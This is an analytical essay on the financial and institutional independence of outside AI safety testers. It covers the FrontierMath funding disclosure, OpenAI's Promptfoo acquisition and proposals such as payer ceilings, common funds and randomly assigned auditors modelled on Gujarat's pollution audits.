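Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 still in preparation, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

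Epoch AI's explanations of the secrecy differ slightly. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had prevented it from disclosing where the money came from and what OpenAI could see. Epoch AI later said that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both can be true if Epoch AI could mention an AI company but not name OpenAI. In that case, it could have given the mathematicians a useful warning without breaking its contract. Besiroglu said that it had told some of them that an AI company was funding the work, but had not done so systematically.

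#### Why OpenAI's access mattered

If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the score would have meant very little. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to do this, but only verbally. OpenAI staff also denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

A company can benefit from the problems without training on them. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could run the benchmark on many small or half-trained models to learn which changes made them better at mathematics. A rival that could only ask Epoch AI to grade its finished models would learn much less. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, and might not have taken part if they had known the benchmark could also help a developer improve its models.

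The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model did much better on the other 250, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen their solutions. But a model that solves a quarter of the problems could show a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two sets by chance, so the check could easily miss light use of the solutions, though it would detect heavy use. The check also wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score but Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet.

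In April 2025, Epoch AI published a much less flattering result for o3 than its client, OpenAI, had reported. The version OpenAI had released to the public solved only about 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's test. OpenAI's earlier figure could still be correct, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, on an earlier set of problems.

#### Was it mission drift?

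Epoch AI's purpose is to improve public understanding of AI, and a hard mathematics benchmark serves that purpose. Epoch AI also says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good, so helping a developer measure its models doesn't contradict its stated mission, though it may have disappointed some contributors. The secrecy did contradict that mission, because Epoch AI let the public believe for more than a month that the benchmark was more independent than it was. It did this because a paying client wanted confidentiality.

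Epoch AI's need for money was part of the reason it took OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. One LessWrong commenter estimated that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI had commissioned. Even the upper figure is less than half of the $4.1 million grant Epoch AI received in April 2024. Epoch AI could therefore probably have survived without OpenAI's money, but it might not have been able to build FrontierMath at the same scale.

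Besiroglu said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and it now commits to disclosing all such agreements. Before accepting a job, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It prefers work it can release publicly and uses its profits mainly to subsidize public research.

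It continued to work for developers. In 2026, it audited FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and evaluated Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on the benchmark. The FrontierMath case is therefore better evidence of a serious lapse in disclosure than of a lasting change in conduct, though a second undisclosed agreement would change that assessment.

### When a developer buys a testing company

No frontier developer is known to have bought one of the outside testers that examine unreleased models. The closest documented purchase is OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo, announced on March 9, 2026. Promptfoo's customers are mostly businesses checking their own AI applications for security flaws and bad behavior. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they had 23 staff and that more than 350,000 developers had used their software. Neither side disclosed the price.

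OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to keep developing the free public version. The public version has so far remained available. In April, Promptfoo described itself as "now part of OpenAI" but still offered side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In June, OpenAI began winding down its competing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo to Evals users (OpenAI, 2026). The sale may therefore have brought Promptfoo more outside users.

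The license also gives users some protection, because anyone can copy the existing code and develop it independently. But the license doesn't require OpenAI to keep improving the tests or to support rivals' models equally well. OpenAI's plans for Frontier give it a reason to put the team's best work there, and the company has not published how the staff divide their time.

Humanloop, a British company, made software that helped businesses evaluate AI applications. In 2025, Anthropic hired its founders and most of its team without buying the company or its technology. Humanloop shut down its service, and its customers had to find another supplier.

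Promptfoo is a fairly easy case because its users run the software on their own machines and can inspect the code, so they don't need to trust OpenAI's opinion of a model. But readers of a report on an unreleased model usually can't repeat the tests, so they have to trust the people who ran them. If a developer bought Apollo, Apollo's reports on that developer would become internal reports, and rival developers might leave, as Scale AI's customers did.

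AI developers may go on to buy firms in related fields. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. If developers buy many such firms, testers will have fewer independent security specialists to hire as consultants.

### Drift toward donors' priorities

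Donors can also cause mission drift. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organizations adapt to whoever controls the resources they can't do without, and this applies to foundations as much as to customers.

Suppose a donor offers $1.9 million for tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. At AVERI's rate, that pays for about four people for a year. If the tester can't hire four more people, it has to move existing staff from other work, such as testing for deception. The donor may be right that biological risks deserve more attention. But if the tester moves staff only because of the money, and does the same for the next donor, donors end up setting its research agenda.

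A restricted grant doesn't prove that the need for money changed a tester's work, because the tester may have proposed the project itself. For example, Epoch AI's donors have paid for work on robotics and biological AI models, which both fit Epoch's purpose of informing the public about AI. Stronger evidence would be a tester repeatedly dropping projects it had called important as soon as a donor lost interest.

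Donors can also influence a tester's judgment. Many donors to safety testing worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so a tester that depends on them may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result than a reassuring one. Fees from a developer would create the opposite incentive. The two incentives don't reliably cancel out, since a tester could exaggerate a risk that interests its donors and play down a different one that embarrasses the developer.

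Governments may become a larger source of the same problem as they pay for more testing. Lester Salamon, a scholar of nonprofits, used the word "vendorism" to describe how charities can distort their missions to win government contracts. A tester could gradually come to run whatever checks a regulation requires, even after those checks are no longer adequate for newer models.

### Signs that outsiders could check

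Staff numbers would be the most useful sign that a tester's work was changing. Each year, a tester could publish how many people worked mainly on testing frontier models, on other research, on products and on policy. Readers would need the numbers as well as the percentages, because testing's share of staff can fall just because other teams have grown. They would also need to know how many experienced researchers had moved between teams, because a tester could move five of them off testing, replace them with five beginners and report no change.

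A tester's record of publishing unwelcome results is harder to interpret. Suppose other testers find serious problems in 30% of the models they examine, and one tester finds none in ten. If that tester used similar methods on similar models, this would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. But testers look for different behaviors and have different access, so a clean record is only a reason to ask questions. These records would be easier to interpret if testers also listed the assessments they had completed but not published.

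The work a tester refuses can show whether its rules cost it any income. Apollo says it refuses pay that depends on results and also turns down work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. A tester could publish how many jobs it had refused and why, without naming the clients. A low number would be ambiguous, since clients who know the rules may not ask.

Changes to a charter or to conflict rules are the easiest sign to check and could appear before any change in the work. If Apollo removed its ban on investments from developers it tests, or reduced the mission directors' powers, outsiders would have a warning before a sale. But they need to know what changed and when. One page of Apollo's website dates its conflict rules to November 26, 2025, and another dates them to August 6, 2026. The later date probably comes from a website update, but a reader can't tell whether Apollo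 also changed the rules that day. Testers could remove that doubt by keeping every old version online with its date.

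## Arrangements meant to make testers less dependent

If a tester published its staff numbers and old versions of its rules, that would help outsiders notice when its work had changed, but it would not make the tester less dependent. Several proposals aim to reduce that dependence, and a hypothetical example shows how much protection they would give.

The invented tester spends $10 million a year, made up of $8 million in fixed costs and $100,000 for each of 20 tests. Four developers pay it $4 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million, and donors give the other $2 million. If the largest developer leaves, income falls by 40% to $6 million, which is less than the fixed costs alone.

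### Reserves and multi-year grants

A reserve of $5 million, or six months' spending, would fill that gap for 15 months. It would also let the tester refuse a contract with bad terms, because it wouldn't need the fee to pay next month's salaries. But a tester that saved 5% of its income every year would need ten years to build that reserve, and it couldn't put restricted grants toward it. Some donors might also object to leaving $5 million unspent when it would pay for almost 11 staff-years at AVERI's budgeted rate.

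Unrestricted grants that last several years give some of the same protection sooner, especially if they end at different times. If three donors make equal three-year grants and one grant ends each year, the tester has to renew a third of the money annually, whereas it could lose all of it at once if the grants ended together.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a testing industry to grow. METR's recent fundraising is a counterexample, but few other testers have done anything similar.

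Reserves and longer grants also leave a tester dependent on the kind of people who gave the money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and includes many AI safety donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the members and the industry. A tester with ten years of donated reserves would face the same criticism.

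### A ceiling on each payer's share

If the invented tester adopted the accountants' 15% threshold as a strict limit, no developer could pay it more than $1.5 million. It would have to give up $3 million from its two largest clients and replace it with money from other sources, none paying more than $1.5 million. Losing the largest developer would then cost it 15% of its income instead of 40%. Without using its reserve, it could still afford only five of its 20 tests until it cut its fixed costs, but a $5 million reserve would now cover the lost income for 40 months.

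If the tester found no new money, the ceiling would cut its budget more than the departure would. Its four developers could provide at most 60% of its income, and donors give only $2 million, so its total income could not exceed $5 million. That would halve its budget to guard against a possible loss of 40%. The tester could instead charge the largest developer less for the same work, but its donors would then be subsidizing that developer.

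*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors, recommends that auditors avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their revenue, but it doesn't set a limit. It notes that the usual benchmarks of 10% or 15% may be too low for AI because there are so few frontier developers, and that an auditor could meet them more easily if it also served other companies or did other work.

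A higher limit would be more realistic but would permit more of the dependence it is supposed to prevent. Other work reduces dependence only if it comes from other clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Under that rule, Apollo could not sell large amounts of its monitoring software to a developer where it has an embedded team.

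The ceiling may also become harder to stay under. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. If the two companies pay for the added work, their share of those evaluators' income will rise unless other income grows as fast.

Some people would apply the same principle to donors. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, argues that no single funder should be "the linchpin" of any evaluator and that AI companies should hold no board seats. Under a strict 15% limit, Epoch AI would have to raise about $129 million from others to keep Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant over the same period. For an organization like that, reducing the largest donor's share each year is more sensible than an immediate ceiling.

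### A common fund

Developers could instead pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the testers. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, though they base the estimate on total capital spending, which covers more than general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for testers and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Testers could report interference through a protected channel, and the fund could penalize companies that retaliated.

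Four companies paying those amounts would provide $40 million to $200 million a year. At AVERI's rate, that would pay for roughly 86 to 430 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, including those at government institutes, so a large fund could easily have more money than it could spend on qualified testers. The fund's income would also shrink if developers cut their investment in a slump, when donors with AI shares might also give less.

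#### The record of the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, is the closest thing to a working common fund. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn provided the money. The total is only slightly more than METR spent in 2024, and the fund has had to spread it over several years and many recipients.

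The fund has made two rounds of grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round, in December 2025, gave just over $5 million to 11 organizations chosen from more than 100 proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. The average grant was about $455,000, enough to employ one person for a year at AVERI's rate. The forum announced these grants about a year after asking for proposals. Some recipients may have had their money sooner, but a tester with eight months of funding left could not count on getting a grant in time.

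The fund makes research grants for particular projects. It does not appear to pay for tests of particular models before release, and a grant gives the recipient no right to test any model. The fund therefore gives testers another source of income, but it does not replace developers' fees or change who controls access.

Developers' control over the fund has also grown. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, ran it at first. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over. Weeks after that announcement, Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent management. Apollo's rules forbid grants from organizations it tests, so it presumably regards the fund as separate from them, but that separation is weaker now that the forum manages the money.

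The forum says it will spend what remains on narrow research projects. It has not announced a yearly contribution from developers that would make the fund permanent.

#### What a fund would do for the invented tester

Suppose the four developers pay into a fund in the same proportions as they used to pay fees, so the largest supplies half the money. The fund gives the hypothetical tester $8 million a year, and donors still give $2 million.

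| Arrangement | Income before | Income after the largest developer leaves | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fees with no ceiling | $10 million | $6 million | 40% |
| 15% ceiling, with new payers found | $10 million | $8.5 million | 15% |
| 15% ceiling, with no new payers | $5 million | $4.25 million | 15% |
| Common fund, developer drops the tester but keeps paying in | $10 million | $10 million | 0% |
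| Common fund, developer stops paying in | $10 million | $6 million | 40% |

The fund fully protects a tester whose report a developer dislikes, as long as the developer has to keep contributing and the fund can find the tester other work. If a developer stops contributing, however, every tester the fund supports loses money at the same time, unless the fund has savings or the other developers pay more. A legal duty to pay would largely solve this problem, and a binding multi-year contract would postpone it.

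The fund would also supply 80% of the tester's income. If it dropped the tester, income would fall to $2 million, a much larger loss than any one developer could cause under direct fees. A common fund would therefore breach a payer ceiling unless it supplied only a small part of each tester's budget or was exempt from the ceiling. An exemption would be reasonable only if developers had no say in the fund's decisions and testers could appeal them.

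### Assigning testers, and the Gujarat experiment

Independent funding helps less if developers can still choose their testers. The best evidence on removing that choice comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator.

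For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in a two-year study of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, from a central pool. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average. This was well below the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the new system's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings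 matched these checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

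The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research center, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants. Air pollution fell and the share of readings within the limit rose, but both changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

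The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Auditors reported much more pollution when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the pay incentive helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a central pool alone would still let plants look for a lenient auditor, and higher pay without checks might just give dishonest auditors more money. The pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would keep paying into one.

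#### A warning about ceilings and rotation

Auditors falsified readings under Gujarat's old system even though it had rules that resemble some proposals for AI testing. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If a team audited 15 plants for equal fees, each plant supplied less than 7% of its audit income, well below the accountants' 15% threshold.

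Earning only a small share of income from each client did not protect honesty, because leniency could win business from all of them. The same could happen in AI testing if several developers preferred lenient reports, and a cap on the share of income from any one payer would not prevent it.

#### What carries over to AI

The experiment supports paying testers enough to do the work properly and checking some of it afterwards. Repeating a fifth of the runs in the earlier base case would cost only about $1,000 in computing. A second tester could also read a random sample of the first tester's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body could have a separate auditor, with equivalent access, repeat an audit.

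Other results are much harder to check. Two good testers can reach different conclusions about the same model because they use different tasks or software, whereas two technicians who sample the same pipe should get similar readings. The developer may also have changed the model by the time the second tester arrives. Repeating a long assessment at a developer would take nearly as many experts as the first. If pay depended on agreement with the second tester, the first might leave out an unusual finding that the second was likely to miss. Paying for accuracy therefore suits routine measurements better than open-ended investigations.

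Random assignment also needs several qualified candidates. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat study, and more firms wanted the assigned work than the study could employ. For some AI risks, only two or three outside organizations may have the necessary expertise, so a developer would have a good idea of which tester to expect. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have high initial costs. AI testers have such costs, so assigning them for two or three years would make more sense than drawing a new tester for every model.

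The largest difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and frontier AI testing is legal. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, although roughly 30% of the plants in the study did not submit one in a given year. The regulator also often imposed severe penalties for extreme pollution, which gave the dirtiest plants a reason to respond to honest reports. A frontier developer that disliked its assigned tester could usually refuse access, unless it had agreed in advance to accept whoever was chosen.

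Governments in India have since adopted random assignment, but it is less clear that they have adopted the central pool. In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules let auditors assigned by a government body enter the site, take samples and obtain relevant documents, but most AI testers have no comparable right.

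### Insurers, customers and governments as payers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and co-authors, lists several other ways to pay for audits. Insurers or businesses that use AI for high-stakes work could pay, a regulator could run a funding pool, or an industry body could collect a levy. The paper favors looking closely at insurers and regulators because they have more reason than a developer to want an accurate result. But it recommends no particular funding arrangement, citing a lack of evidence, and calls for urgent research and progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. By early December, the field had more proposals but apparently no shared fund that routinely paid for tests of unreleased models.

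An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to want to know how likely they are. It also has reason to ignore harms that its policy excludes or that would cost far more than its maximum payout. Developers choose their insurers, so they could switch to one that used less demanding testers. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance to handle and that insurers' incentives would depend on strong liability laws.

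The auditing paper proposes new payment models and rules for auditors. Auditors would disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods when moving to or from a developer, and never accept pay that depended on results. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. A separate body with government backing would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

Such rules could exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work. The paper therefore suggests letting recent employees of developers serve as subcontractors with narrow tasks, but it acknowledges that an auditor could lead an audit in name only while a subcontractor did the real work. Several of the paper's authors also work for METR, Apollo or Epoch AI, which could gain from more spending on audits. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but people with no stake in the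 industry should help design any levy.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to provide accreditation, funding and independence. This would be simpler than several separate institutions, but a tester that lost the body's approval could lose both its permission to work and its income. It would be safer to separate decisions about accreditation from decisions about funding.

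Public contracts and legally required audits could bring testers more money. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. But if one government supplied $8 million of the invented tester's $10 million income, a change of government or budget could cost it 80% of that income. If developers paid for the required audits directly, the law would increase demand without making testers less dependent on developers' fees.

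### Guaranteed access and tokens

Even a tester with many donors, a large reserve and no fees from developers can lose access to a developer's models for publishing a harsh report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. In the top grade, someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, who also has enforceable rights of access. METR meets the payment condition but generally still needs developers' consent for access.

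*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes contracts that specify what an auditor may examine and when a company may restrict or end access, with a mediator to settle disputes quickly. Auditors would also get enough time and computing power, and could draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withheld information without a good reason. Standard terms would spare a small tester from negotiating each of these points with a much larger company and would help readers compare reports.

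The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, is meant to make testers less dependent on developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He also argues that it does not cover pending job offers and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The access problem is the hardest to fix, because good terms for one test do not oblige a developer to invite the tester back.

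A longer commitment would reduce that pressure. A developer could promise a tester access to all of its most capable models for three years, whatever the tester found. A mediator would decide whether a security breach justified ending the agreement early. The tester would still worry about renewal in the third year, much as it does with a multi-year grant. Only a legal right of access, or having testers assigned by someone the developer couldn't overrule, would remove that worry.

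Guaranteed tokens are easier to arrange. A developer could promise a fixed amount each year, or a common fund could give testers cash to buy tokens from any developer. Cash has another advantage when testers use AI to analyze their results. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an auditor using the same underlying model as the audited company is likely to share its blind spots. A tester with free tokens from only one developer may have little choice but to use that developer's model, whereas one with cash can use a rival's if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it. Neither cash nor a fixed allowance would guarantee the higher speed limits and the access without safety filters that METR's investigators needed at OpenAI.

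### Shared computing and security

Sharing equipment reduces the amount each tester has to raise. Suppose four testers each rent eight dedicated H100 chips all year but use them only a quarter of the time. At $2.50 per chip-hour, they pay about $701,000 in total. One shared set of eight would cost about $175,000. The saving would be smaller in practice, because several testers may need the chips in the same week before a developer releases a model.

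A shared facility could also protect both sides' secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments where the auditor can examine a model but cannot copy it, and the developer cannot watch the tests. These environments can be built with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer designed to keep even its operator from reading the data inside. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

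Testers that shared a facility would depend on whoever ran it. A developer that ran it could still slow or stop their work. If a public body or a jointly owned nonprofit ran it, no single developer could shut the testers out, but each could still refuse to supply its model. As with a shared security team, one fault could affect every user at once.
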